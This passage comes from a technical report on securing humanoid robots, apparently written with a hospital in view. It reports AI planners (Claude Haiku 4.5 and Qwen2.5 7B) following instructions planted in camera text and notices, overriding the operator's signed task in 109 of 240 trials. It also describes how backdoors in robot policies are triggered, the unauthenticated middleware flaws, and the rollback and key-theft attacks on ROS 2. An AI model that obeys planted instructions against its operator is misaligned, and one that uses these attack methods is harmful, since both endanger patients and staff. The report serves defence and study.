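| Removing up to 10% of the neurons | State Backdoor | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Steering attention to meaningful parts of the picture | State Backdoor | 90.0% | 89.7% |

Compression and noise can destroy a trigger that depends on a faint pattern of pixels. They don't stop a trigger such as a mug, which is still recognizable in a blurry picture, and a model that couldn't recognize mugs would be useless in a kitchen. State Backdoor's trigger isn't in the picture at all, so defences that work on pictures can't remove it. Halving the picture quality left the attack's success rate at 86% and made the robot noticeably worse at its normal work.

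These results are discouraging, but they don't show that defence is hopeless. The people who invented the attacks also ran the tests, mostly using defences designed for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues write that they knew of no defence made specifically for VLAs. A team that spent a year trying to catch these backdoors might do much better.

Detection is more advanced for language models. Al Nahian and colleagues describe scanners that look for words which strongly predict one fixed output, and others that get a model to reveal fragments of its poisoned training data, from which they reconstruct the trigger. They argue that using many triggers at once would weaken both methods, but did not test this. A policy is harder to scan because its trigger could be any object, in any position, or a pose of the robot itself, whereas a language model has a fixed list of words to search.

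For policies, Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for parts of a model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This may produce many false alarms, since they also found that the vision and language parts of an ordinary model barely change. In DropVLA, Xu and colleagues recommend searching training data for rare recordings in which the robot does something dangerous at a critical moment. They also suggest checking the forces on the gripper before letting it open. The gripper check is the more promising of their two proposals because it doesn't require finding the backdoor. It belongs to a wider group of methods that filter a policy's output.

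### What a thousand good trials prove

A hospital might try to settle the matter by testing. Suppose the handover policy completes 1,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The limit for n trials is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

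At this limit, a robot that makes 200 handovers a day and fails 0.3% of the time would fail about four times a week. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the hospital would need three million trials without a failure, which would take one robot almost six years at one minute each.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If nobody in the 1,000 successful trials wore a red lanyard, the robot could still fail every time someone does. If one handover in 5,000 involves a red lanyard, 1,000 randomly chosen trials have only an 18% chance of including at least one. But any attacker can buy a red lanyard and wear it into the ward.

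Testers can search for triggers. Trying 200 everyday objects in 20 positions each takes 4,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. The positions matter because DropVLA's trigger stopped working when it was moved to the middle of the picture. If the trigger also needs a particular phrase, as BackdoorVLA's does, testing 1,000 candidate phrases raises the total to four million runs. Testers would still miss a trigger that depends on the starting pose unless they varied that too.

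Such a search is still worth doing because it can catch badly made backdoors. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave a planner ten triggers chosen by older methods, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. A tester would notice that within minutes. Their own method reduced the rate to 2.5%, which a short test could miss.

Small tests can also make a backdoored policy look more reliable than it is. Ten successes in ten runs, as in the workshop experiment, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The strength of any claim that a backdoor leaves normal performance unchanged therefore depends on the number of runs.

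### When nobody attacked the policy

An update from an honest publisher, with a valid signature and accurate records, can fail in the same way. Retraining changes millions of weights at once, and improving one skill can damage another that nobody thought to test.

A maker who compares only average success rates can miss such damage. Al Nahian and colleagues compared planners trained only on clean data with planners whose training data included poisoned examples. They gave both kinds instructions without any trigger and ran the plans in a household simulator. For one language model, the average success rate was 68.8% with clean training and 70.7% with poisoned training. But with poisoned training, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for "work on computer" and from 91.4% to 69.9% for "read book", while it rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for "watch TV". The attackers wanted normal performance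 to stay the same, so they had no reason to make the robot worse at reading.

Training a policy on a narrow set of tasks can leave it unable to do others. The models in *BadVLA* completed at least 95% of the tasks in the LIBERO set they had trained on. But even with no trigger in view, they completed none of the tasks in the other three sets until they had further training. A policy that a humanoid maker fine-tunes for a hospital ward may therefore fail in the kitchen.

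Comparing versions takes many runs. Suppose an update lowers the success rate in some situation from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of failures. By a standard calculation, testers need about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They need that many for every situation they care about, and they have to start again with the next update.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that no factory test can predict what a model trained on internet data will do when it meets an unfamiliar object in a messy room. In its example, a robot pouring boiling water tilts the kettle and moves its arm the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A test that checks only the pouring motion would pass both.

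Whether a policy is malicious or merely unverified matters less to the owner than one might expect, but intent does affect timing. An accidental fault appears at random, while an attacker can trigger a fault when the robot is holding something dangerous, and can trigger the same fault in many robots at once.

### From arms on tables to humanoids

Researchers planted all the backdoors above in their own models, so these examples show what is possible, not how often it happens. Surve and colleagues knew of no major attack on a humanoid in 2025, but this is weak evidence about backdoors, because a robot dropping an object looks much the same whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary error. The policy on the Franka arm normally fails 71% of the time, so few people would investigate one more failure.

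Attackers also have easier options at present. Someone who wants to control a G1 with old firmware can use a flaw in its wireless set-up instead of waiting months for a poisoned recording to reach a product. Backdoors will become more attractive as makers fix such flaws. An update to the firmware or the login system doesn't change the policy's weights, so it leaves the backdoor in place.

None of these experiments used a humanoid. The physical tests used arms on fixed or wheeled bases, often with a stationary camera. A humanoid's cameras move with its head and body, so the trigger's size and position in the image would keep changing. DropVLA's fall from 99% to 20% suggests that this could weaken some attacks considerably. But some attacks did not weaken outside the simulator. BackdoorVLA succeeded in 48% of simulated trials and 50% of physical ones with the model that Li and colleagues used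 on the real arm. State Backdoor mostly did better on the SO-101 than in LIBERO.

There are also reasons to expect these attacks to work on humanoids. Humanoid makers use the same kinds of base model, and INFUSE hides its backdoor in the parts of the model that recognize objects and interpret language, which work much the same way whatever the robot's body. A starting-pose trigger might even suit humanoids, since many of their tasks begin from the same standing posture and they have far more joints where a small change could be hidden.

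On most current humanoids, a separate controller handles balance, so a backdoor in the policy above it would probably make the robot drop something, reach for the wrong place or stop, rather than fall over. Designs such as SENTINEL lack that protection because one policy controls the whole body directly. Even a dropped object can cause serious harm, since a humanoid, unlike an arm bolted to a workbench, may be carrying a pan of hot oil past a child when its hand opens.

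## Which programs on the robot may send motion commands?

A policy with a backdoor can do more harm if it can send commands straight to the motors, because the balance controller then cannot change or reject them. The robot's middleware largely determines whether the policy can do this, and on many robots the middleware lets any program send any message.

### Open by default

A ROS 2 program normally relies on DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industrial messaging standard, to deliver the messages it publishes on a topic. When a program starts, its DDS software announces on the local network which topics the program publishes and reads. If the DDS software of another program finds a topic with the same name and message type among its own, the two programs connect directly, without a central server that could refuse the connection.

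Programs find each other only if they use the same domain number, which isn't secret and defaults to 0. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues explain in *SROS2* (2022) that DDS by default lets any program join any domain without authentication. The messages are also unencrypted, as Deng, Xu and colleagues note in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). If a robot carries motor commands over DDS, a laptop on the same network can therefore publish them as easily as the balance controller can.

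ROS 2 allows several publishers on one topic, and a message doesn't normally tell the receiving program who sent it. If the receiver acts on the newest message, whoever publishes most often has the most influence. Suppose genuine messages arrive r times a second and forged ones f times a second, both at even intervals, with f at least as large as r. Each genuine message is the newest for an average of 1/(2f) seconds before a forged one replaces it. The genuine sender is then in control for this share of the time:

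r / (2f)

If a policy sends a new sequence of movements twice a second and an intruder sends 60 forged messages a second, the policy would control the robot less than 2% of the time.

### Robots that took commands from strangers

NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* describes a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2 that let anyone on the robot's local network send it Python code to run with root access. The DDS topic for adding custom actions had neither authentication nor authorization. The robot saved the code and assigned it to a button on the controller, and the code ran when somebody next pressed that button. The assignment survived restarts, so the attacker did not have to be connected when the code ran. The flaw affects firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU version. The entry lists no fixed version, and it covers only the Go2, not Unitree's humanoids.

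Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, the four-legged robot whose control page needed no login, had other unprotected connections. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that the link between the robot and the operator's tablet had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the tablet and send any valid command. Inside the robot, ROS 2 ran without authentication, and the internal router gave a network address to any device plugged in. The operator's app also contained credentials for the robot's Wi-Fi and for remote login.

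The next advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), describes another flaw, which lets someone on the local network disconnect the genuine operator, take control of the robot and keep the operator from regaining it. INCIBE reported no exploitation of the six flaws in its two advisories, but also no solution for them.

Some motion proposals never pass through DDS. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, can run a policy on a powerful server and send the movements to a client program on the robot, which carries them out. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* reports that robots finished tasks about twice as fast with this setup because they no longer paused for the next prediction. But according to NVD (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 left the channel between server and client unauthenticated and unencrypted. Both ends also loaded incoming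 data with pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Anyone who could reach this channel over the network could therefore run programs on the server or the robot's computer.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that two researchers found the flaw independently. One told LeRobot's developers in December 2025, and they acknowledged the risk in January. The other, Valentin Lobstein of the security firm VulnCheck, published details in April, when the flaw was still unpatched. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said the library had mainly been a research tool, so "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now".

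It is unclear whether the flaw still exists. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* lists a fix as planned for version 0.6.0. That version came out on 7 July 2026, but its announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions neither the flaw nor a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws, gives 0.5.1 as the last affected version and lists no fixed one. The entry last changed nine days after the release, so 0.6.0 may be missing from the affected versions either because it contains the fix or because nobody had tested it.

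LeRobot supports the Unitree G1, so humanoid owners should keep the policy server on a private network until they have confirmed a fix. Removing pickle would not be enough, because as long as neither end checks the other's identity, a stranger could still send false images to the server or false motion commands to the robot.

### How DDS Security admits a program

DDS Security, an optional extension of DDS, can close these open topics. The SROS2 tools create the keys and files it needs for ROS 2. Whoever configures the robot acts as the certificate authority, the party whose signature all the programs trust. Each program needs a private key and three signed files.

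The identity certificate ties the program's name to its public key. The permissions file lists which topics the program may publish and which it may read. A typical file forbids everything it doesn't list, an approach called default deny. The governance file sets the rules for the whole domain, such as whether programs without a certificate may join, which topics have restricted access and whether messages need encryption. The one that SROS2 generates bars programs without a certificate, requires permission checks for both reading and publishing, and requires encryption of the data on every topic.

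When the learned policy starts, its DDS software checks the signatures on its permissions and governance files. It then performs a handshake with every other program in the domain. In each handshake, the two programs exchange certificates and permissions files, and each checks that the authority signed the ones it received. Each also signs a fresh random number from the other, as a robot does when it identifies itself to a server.

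During the same exchange they agree on a secret that nobody listening can learn. With the classic Diffie-Hellman method, one program picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the other picks b and sends gᵇ. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number, and g is public. Both can then compute the same value:

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ

An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but has no practical way to compute the shared value from them. The programs use the shared value to protect the keys for their later messages.

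Before two programs connect on a topic, each side's DDS software checks the other's permissions. If an intruder alters the policy's DDS software to skip this check, the receiving program still has the policy's signed permissions file and can reject its messages.

SROS2 assigns these files to an enclave, a group of one or more programs that share credentials. A developer can create one enclave per program or one for the entire robot. A single enclave is much easier to manage, but it gives every program the rights of the most powerful one.

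The tools can also write a first set of permissions by recording which topics the programs on a running robot use. This saves a lot of typing. But if a malicious skill is already running, the tools will record its topics as legitimate, so somebody has to read the permissions before signing them.

### Five programs on one robot

In this invented example, the hospital's humanoid runs a learned policy, a remote-control program, a balance controller, a safety monitor and a logger. Each has its own enclave, and the motors' software accepts commands only from the balance controller.

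| Program | Policy proposals | Operator proposals | Stop requests | Robot state | Motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Publish | – | – | Read | – |
| Remote control | – | Publish | Publish | Read | – |
| Balance controller | Read | Read | Read | Publish | Publish |
| Safety monitor | Read | Read | Publish | Read | Read |
| Logger | Read | Read | Read | Read | Read |

With security off, each of the five programs could publish on all five topics, giving 25 combinations. The table allows six of these. The logger can't publish anything, so an intruder who takes it over learns a lot about the hospital but can't move the robot.

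The policy and the operator publish on separate topics so that the balance controller can easily tell a nurse's commands from the policy's. Only one program has permission to publish on each topic, so the topic identifies the sender.

If the policy tries to publish a motor command, its own DDS software blocks the message, because the motor command topic isn't in the policy's permissions file. The policy's proposals can reach the motors only through the balance controller, which can limit or ignore them.

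### What it costs and who uses it

Encryption adds delay, and a balance controller can tolerate little delay. The slow public-key calculations happen only during the handshake. Every pair of programs needs one handshake, so n programs need n(n − 1)/2. The five programs above need 10, while 50 programs would need 1,225, which could noticeably slow the robot's start-up.

After that, the programs use AES, which is much faster. A processor with built-in AES instructions can encrypt at least a gigabyte per second. At that speed, a 600-byte command for 30 joints takes less than a microsecond to encrypt, while a controller that updates the motors 500 times a second has 2,000 microseconds per update. An uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 900 microseconds to encrypt and the same to decrypt, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33,000 microseconds between them.

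These are estimates for the encryption alone. Handling secured messages adds further delay, which varies with the robot's software and hardware, so a maker has to measure it on the robot. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such delays often led developers to switch the protection off, but it doesn't give the delays. The governance file can set different rules for different topics, so a developer who finds encrypted pictures too slow could still protect the motor commands.

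There is little evidence on how many robots use SROS2. In a survey of ROS users cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 73% thought they hadn't invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% had invested at all. A team can invest in security without enabling SROS2, though, so the survey doesn't measure its use. SROS2 is probably uncommon, because it does nothing until somebody sets it up, and two commercial robots, the Go2 and the Vision 60, have run without authentication on their internal messages.

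Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think developers skip security partly because it is hard to configure. In 2022, their own tools, SROS2, still had no dedicated way to deliver the finished keys and files to the robots safely.

### Withdrawn permissions that still worked

Deng and colleagues studied what an attacker could do when SROS2 was on and correctly configured. They assumed the attacker fully controls one robot in a fleet, including its certificates. They extracted the 23 functions that matter most for messaging from ROS 2's more than 500,000 lines of code and built a formal model of how programs use these functions. A checking program then searched the model for states that break the security requirements. It found four flaws, all present in the three ROS 2 versions the team examined, though this method can miss others.

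| Flaw | What the attacker's robot can do | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Old permissions files stay valid | Load an earlier file with wider permissions | A cleaning robot kept access to automatic doors and closed them on other robots |
| New permissions apply only after a restart | Keep the program running and avoid the new limits | A robot published false locations for another robot, which crashed |
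| By default, some message details are signed but not encrypted | Work out which programs exchange messages | A robot tracked the others around a clinic |
| Permissions files are plain text and often list too much | Read what other robots may do | Not tested |

Reusing an old permissions file is a rollback attack, like reinstalling an old update. Having the files expire sooner would limit the damage but would mean renewing them often.

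The team repeated the attacks with three TurtleBot3s, small wheeled robots, in a warehouse task. False location messages made a targeted robot crash into walls and other robots. When the team switched on the robots' obstacle avoidance, the targeted robot stopped moving because the avoidance program conflicted with its commands. This check close to the wheels thus prevented collisions even though the access control had failed.

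ROS 2's maintainers acknowledged the flaws. By the time the paper came out, the test version of ROS 2 included instructions for revoking certificates manually, but no automatic method. Other developers had written patches for the unencrypted details, but the main version did not include them. That was in 2022, so a buyer should ask the maker which of these fixes its ROS 2 version contains, and test whether a withdrawn permissions file still works.

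Deng and colleagues also built a replacement for the access control. It encrypts each message so that only approved recipients can open it, and recipients discard anything from senders not on their list. It stopped the three attacks they had tested. But it needs a public-key operation for each recipient of each message, so it would probably suit messages between robots better than commands sent to the motors 500 times a second.

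### Stolen keys

Sakib and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which the intruder had genuine credentials. The target was a QCar2, a small self-driving test vehicle, with SROS2 turned on and a separate enclave for each program. The team altered the software package that contains the SROS2 tools. When the owner created keys with the altered tools, the tools worked normally but also sent copies of the keys to the attacker, disguised as routine network traffic.

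Before the keys were stolen, SROS2 hid all protected topics from the attacker's computer, even though it was on the same network. With the stolen keys, the computer joined as a legitimate program and published forged messages 60 times a second. Forged driving commands made the car brake on a clear road or speed up until it crashed. Forged reports that appeared to come from the camera program made the car stop too early or drive past a stop sign.

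In the laboratory setup, the attacker's receiver was on the same private network as the owner's computer. A real attacker would need a route out of the owner's network and would also have to get the owner to install the package. Getting the owner to install it seems plausible, because many ROS packages come from small third parties.

Keeping each program's private key in a security chip would have prevented those keys from being copied. The authority's key needs even more protection, because anyone who steals it can issue new identities with any permissions they like. The SROS2 command that sets up a new robot also creates this key, which should be kept on a computer with no network connection, like the root keys of an update system. The altered package could still be on that computer, but it couldn't send anything out.

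SROS2 can use separate authorities for identities and permissions, and there is good reason to do so. Sakib and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when one authority does both jobs, a program can sign its own permissions file and other programs will accept the file.

### What topic permissions miss

A permissions file controls which program may use which topic, but not what the program's messages contain. The red-lanyard policy publishes its proposals on the correct topic, so its permissions don't stop it. Catching that error requires checking each proposal against the robot's task.

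An intruder who hijacks a program can use all of its rights, so the consequences depend on which program it is. In the five-program example, an intruder in the remote-control program can propose any motion the operator could. An intruder in the safety monitor can stop the robot at the worst moment or suppress a necessary stop. An intruder who controls the balance controller also controls the motors, so that program should be as small as possible and should not load downloaded files.

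A policy with permission to publish motion proposals can still publish too many. If it sends thousands a second, it can keep the balance controller so busy that the controller reads a stop request late. Deng and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't prevent such flooding, and that stopping insiders from doing it is an unsolved problem. The balance controller can partly address this by reading stop requests first and keeping only the newest proposal from each source.

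### Who wins when two programs disagree

The nurse's remote control and the learned policy may both have permission to propose motions, and their proposals may conflict. The balance controller, or a small program in front of it, needs a rule for choosing between them. On wheeled robots, ROS developers often use the open-source program twist_mux, which gives each source of speed commands a priority and a time limit. If a source sends nothing for longer than its limit, the source with the next-highest priority takes over.

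That time limit would be dangerous on the hospital's robot. Say a nurse takes control because the policy is about to hand medicine to the wrong person. If an attacker then jams the nurse's link for half a second, control returns to the policy, which continues the handover. A safer rule is that the policy regains control only when the operator deliberately gives it back. If the link fails, the robot stops its task and stands still with both feet on the ground.

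Switching between sources of motion commands can be hazardous, because the two may be commanding different arm positions at that moment. LeRobot 0.6.0 has a mode in which a person watches the policy run, presses a key or foot pedal when it goes wrong, and takes over with a second arm used as a controller. According to Hugging Face, a motorized control arm first moves to match the robot's pose, so the switch causes no jerk. A humanoid needs something similar for its whole body, since a sudden change of target could upset its balance.

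Priority also makes authentication more important. On a Vision 60, an intruder who disconnects the operator would inherit the operator's priority. Anyone who could open the control page could also trigger the emergency stop. But if stop requests are strictly checked, a nurse whose certificate expired overnight might be unable to stop the robot. The simplest solution is a physical stop button on the robot's body that doesn't depend on ROS 2. A visitor can misuse it, but only while standing next to the robot, where others can see who pressed it.

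### Walls between programs

Topic permissions work only if no program can read another program's keys. If all five programs run under the same user account, an intruder who controls the policy can read the balance controller's private key from the disk and publish motor commands in its name. The intruder may not need the key if the policy's account can open the motors' hardware connection directly, since DDS rules don't apply there.

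The operating system can prevent both. Each program gets its own account or container, can read only its own credentials, and can open only the devices it needs. Only the balance controller's account can open the connection to the motors, and the policy's account needs little more than the cameras and the graphics processor. A flaw like LeRobot's would then give an attacker control of the policy but not of the whole robot. Isolation fails if the attacker's code gains root access, as it did on the Go2, because root can read every file.

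A separate computer for balance is a stronger barrier. An intruder with root access on the policy's computer still can't read the balance computer's memory or keys, and a crash on the policy's computer doesn't stop the balance computer from keeping the robot upright. The protection from such a computer, including the one on the G1 EDU, depends on which messages it accepts. If it carries out motor commands from anyone on the internal network, an intruder can move the robot without breaking into it. For the hospital's robot, the link between the computers should carry only proposals, stop requests and the robot's state.

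### Taking a permission away

A hospital that learns its robot's handover policy has a backdoor will want to withdraw the policy's permission to propose motions. Issuing a stricter permissions file isn't enough, because a running program doesn't load the new file until it restarts, and a hijacked program could keep using the old one. Deng and colleagues suggest replacing a program's certificate whenever its permissions change, and making all programs leave the network and rejoin so that the new rules take effect.

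On a humanoid, "all programs" includes the balance controller, which can't safely restart while the robot is standing. The hospital should therefore start with the balance controller's own list of command sources. An authenticated administrator tells the controller to ignore the policy's topic and move into a stable stance. This change takes effect at once and needs no new certificates. The operating system then ends the policy's process and blocks it from restarting. The hospital can leave the new certificates until the robot is sitting down or hanging in its support frame.

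## How can each proposed motion be checked against the task the robot was given?

Topic permissions control which programs may request movement, but a program with the right permissions can still request motions that don't match the robot's task. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from a hospital. An operator asks a robot to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's actions treats the notice as a change of orders and plans a new route.

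A check for physical safety would approve every step of the new route, because the robot stays in the public corridor, keeps to its speed limit and touches nobody. But the operator asked for Station 101, and a notice on a wall doesn't give the robot permission to go elsewhere. Even if the notice is true, the operator should decide where the medicine goes next.

### Authorized and safe

Authorization and safety are separate properties, and an action can have either one without the other.

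| Proposed action | Authorized? | Safe? | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the clear corridor to Station 101 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep walking to Station 101 as a porter steps in front | Yes | No | No |
| Walk along the clear corridor to Station 103 | No | Yes | No |
| Stop outside a private office and film it | No | Yes | No |

AuthGuard-R therefore uses two independent checks, or gates, and the robot acts only if both accept:

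run(a, s, t) = authorized(a, s, t) AND safe(a, s)

Here a is the action, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and t is the time. The robot has to repeat both checks for every action because the results change. Picking up P1 is authorized before the delivery but not after, and handing it over is authorized at 14:20 but not at 14:40.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses a broader term for this kind of decision, "runtime action authorization". It means deciding, just before a model's proposal becomes movement, whether the available evidence justifies carrying it out. The paper lists five possible outcomes: authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback such as a safe stop, or refer it to a person.

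Or's definition also covers the quality of the robot's information. In one example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, but its view is obstructed and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The robot shouldn't proceed, even though the instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless and the model's confidence is high.

The paper's listed affiliation is STATE16, a company Or founded and runs. The definition is useful regardless, but this connection is a reason for more caution about the review's main conclusion, that none of the eleven research fields it covers provides a complete authorization layer.

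### A signed task

AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a task token, a structured list of what the robot may do, digitally signed by the operator. A program drafts the fields, with a language model's help if necessary. Fixed rules check the format, and the operator confirms the result before signing. After that, only the structured fields determine what the robot may do, and the original request stays on file as an explanation.

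The table shows the main fields for the medicine delivery, with some invented values.

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Robot identity | This robot only | Using the token on a stronger robot |
| Actions | Walk, pick up, carry, hand over | Recording video |
| Objects | Package P1 | Swapping the package |
| Regions | Desk A, public corridor, Station 101 | Delivering to Station 103 |
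| Limits | Maximum speed and grip force | Moving faster or gripping harder than the task needs |
| State conditions | Hand over only at Station 101 | Letting go of the package in the corridor |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Using the token tomorrow |
| Single-use number | A fresh random value | Repeating a finished delivery |
| Approval rule | One operator | Entering a restricted area without a supervisor's approval |

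Planners describe actions in different ways, so another program converts each proposal into a standard form with fields such as action, object and destination. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the program rejects the proposal or asks for clarification.

Each value also has a label that records where it came from, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, the microphone or the language model. The label determines what the value may change, but doesn't show whether it is true. Only an operator or supervisor can set the destination. The camera can report that a door is shut, and a trusted sensor can update the robot's position. The "103" on the notice has a camera label, so it can influence the planner's proposal but can't replace the "101" in the token.

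When the robot finishes the delivery, a register marks the token as used, so a copy of the token can't authorize anything. An attacker who can restore an old backup of the register could make the token valid again, which is another rollback attack. A counter that can only increase would prevent this. The robot must also get its identity from a source that an attacker can't rewrite, such as a key in a protected chip.

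The gate records every decision in an audit log. Each record's hash is computed from the record and the previous hash, as in the start-up measurement, so changing an old record changes every later hash. Somebody could still replace the whole log, so the gate regularly signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that even an attacker who fully controls the planner can't make the gate accept an action the token doesn't allow without forging a signature or breaking the hash function. But the proof assumes that the standard form describes each action correctly, that the robot's reported location is correct and that nobody has tampered with the gate. On a real robot, these assumptions are much more likely to fail than the signature. If the robot's location software reports Station 101 while the robot is standing at Station 103, the gate will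 approve the handover.

### Testing planted instructions

The team tested how often two language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, obeyed planted instructions when acting as planners. Each model received a task along with text that contradicted it, presented as coming from a camera, a microphone or a printed note. In half of the trials, this text followed a fixed template. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote it after seeing the planner's last response. The test used no robot or simulator. The models wrote out their proposed actions, and the gate checked them.

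| Planner | Followed the planted instruction, fixed templates | Followed it, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The planners followed the planted instruction in 109 of the 240 trials, and the gate refused all 109 resulting actions. With the templates, Claude followed all ten instructions to swap the object but only one of the other 50. Qwen followed every template instruction except those to use a tool or sensor that the task didn't allow. A hospital that replaced Claude with Qwen could see compliance with planted instructions rise from under 20% to over 80%, which is a good reason to keep the authority to change a task outside the language model.

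The gate's perfect score is less informative because the team counted an action as unauthorized if it changed a field that the token protects, and the gate compares those same fields. Any correctly programmed gate should refuse every such action. *AEROS* (2026), which describes a robot control system with rule-based permissions, reports a similar result, in which the rules blocked every invalid request in 1,800 permission checks. *AEROS* calls this "deterministic by construction" and treats the test as a search for programming errors.

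Chepuri and Srivastava found one error, which was in the token rather than the gate. In an early run, the planner proposed returning to base, and the gate accepted because the token lacked the condition that the battery be low. Once the team added that condition, the gate refused the same action.

The team also wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but unauthorized. The safety check alone accepted all eleven, as intended, while the two gates together refused them and accepted all seven legitimate actions. With only seven legitimate actions tested, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 35%. The 240 planner trials can't narrow this range because they were all attacks.

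### Skills with stated permissions

A task token sets limits for a single errand. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that also sets limits on each skill. Each skill comes in a package with a file that lists its inputs, required permissions, risk level, the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and how to undo it. For example, a grasping skill needs a visible object, a ready arm and permission to handle things. To undo the grasp, the robot lets go and pulls back its arm.

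The framework first checks whether the skill is registered and permitted in the current environment. It then checks the particular request and can allow it, change it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Near people, for instance, it may allow a grasp but reduce the speed and force. While the skill runs, a monitor checks for violations, because a request that was acceptable at the start may become unacceptable when someone walks in.

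Qin and colleagues tested this in a simulator, using an industrial arm on a mobile base. They compared it with five alternatives, including their own versions of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard. AutoRT screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard checks plans in two stages. They ran 1,000 trials of each method.

| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Unsafe continuation after a violation | Recovery from failures |
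|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the start | 59.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| The full framework | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The framework was no better than the AutoRT and RoboGuard versions at stopping unauthorized actions before they began. It did better once an action was under way and conditions changed or something failed. Four of the alternatives score 100% for unsafe continuation simply because they have no monitor to stop them.

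The 22.2% also depends on the detection probability the team chose for the simulated monitor. This probability averaged 60% across the four environments, and the monitor detected 61.3% of violations. The experiment therefore shows how much a monitor of that sensitivity would help, but not whether anyone can build one. The monitor detected people coming too close only 24.8% of the time, mainly because it ignored them in every environment except the one meant for shared spaces. A hospital would have to use the shared-space setting throughout.

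The framework refused none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and expect wrongful refusals in real use.

### From a room number to joint angles

Both systems check named actions. "Go to Station 101" includes a destination that a program can compare with a token. But the learned policy that Shao and colleagues ran on a G1 outputs joint targets and walking commands, which don't specify a room, a package or a person. AuthGuard-R doesn't accept proposals with missing fields, so it wouldn't accept any of these outputs if it received them directly.

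Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fit policies that turn camera images straight into movement. They suggest limiting the speed and working area of such a policy, or having a planner call it as a named skill so that the gate can check the call. The second option suits humanoids with separate layers, but it works only if the policy does what the call specifies.

Experiments with simulated robots give reason to doubt that a proposed motion follows from the instruction the robot was given. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with a meaningless string of letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. When the bottle was missing, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions. It completed 44.6% of its attempts at 24 tabletop tasks, compared with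 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions, because the scenes were so similar to the training data that the policy could identify the task from the picture alone.

Policies are also poor at following instructions about how to do a task, such as which path to take, according to *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026). A policy that ignores its instructions will still pick up the right package if it is the only one on the trolley. If P1 and P2 are side by side, the policy may take P2 even with a valid token for P1.

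*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution. The robot's policy first writes its next step in words, such as "pick up the soup", and then generates several possible movement sequences. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and a vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. On familiar tasks, the written steps were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't achieve them. Checking the movements improved success by 8%. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, the method succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method.

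A gate like AuthGuard-R could check the written step against the token, while Wu and colleagues' method checks whether the movement achieves that step. Together they would link a signed task to joint targets, though neither team tested this combination. Several obstacles remain:

- The experiments were all in simulation, where the program could copy the scene exactly. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the ward to predict the results of its movements.
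- Checking ten sequences took 347 milliseconds. That is acceptable once per step, but too slow for every run of movements from a policy like the one on the G1, which had little time to spare.
- The vision-language model sometimes misjudges a result, especially when the grip is hard to see or something blocks the view.
- The method picks the best of the available sequences, whereas a security check must be able to refuse them all.

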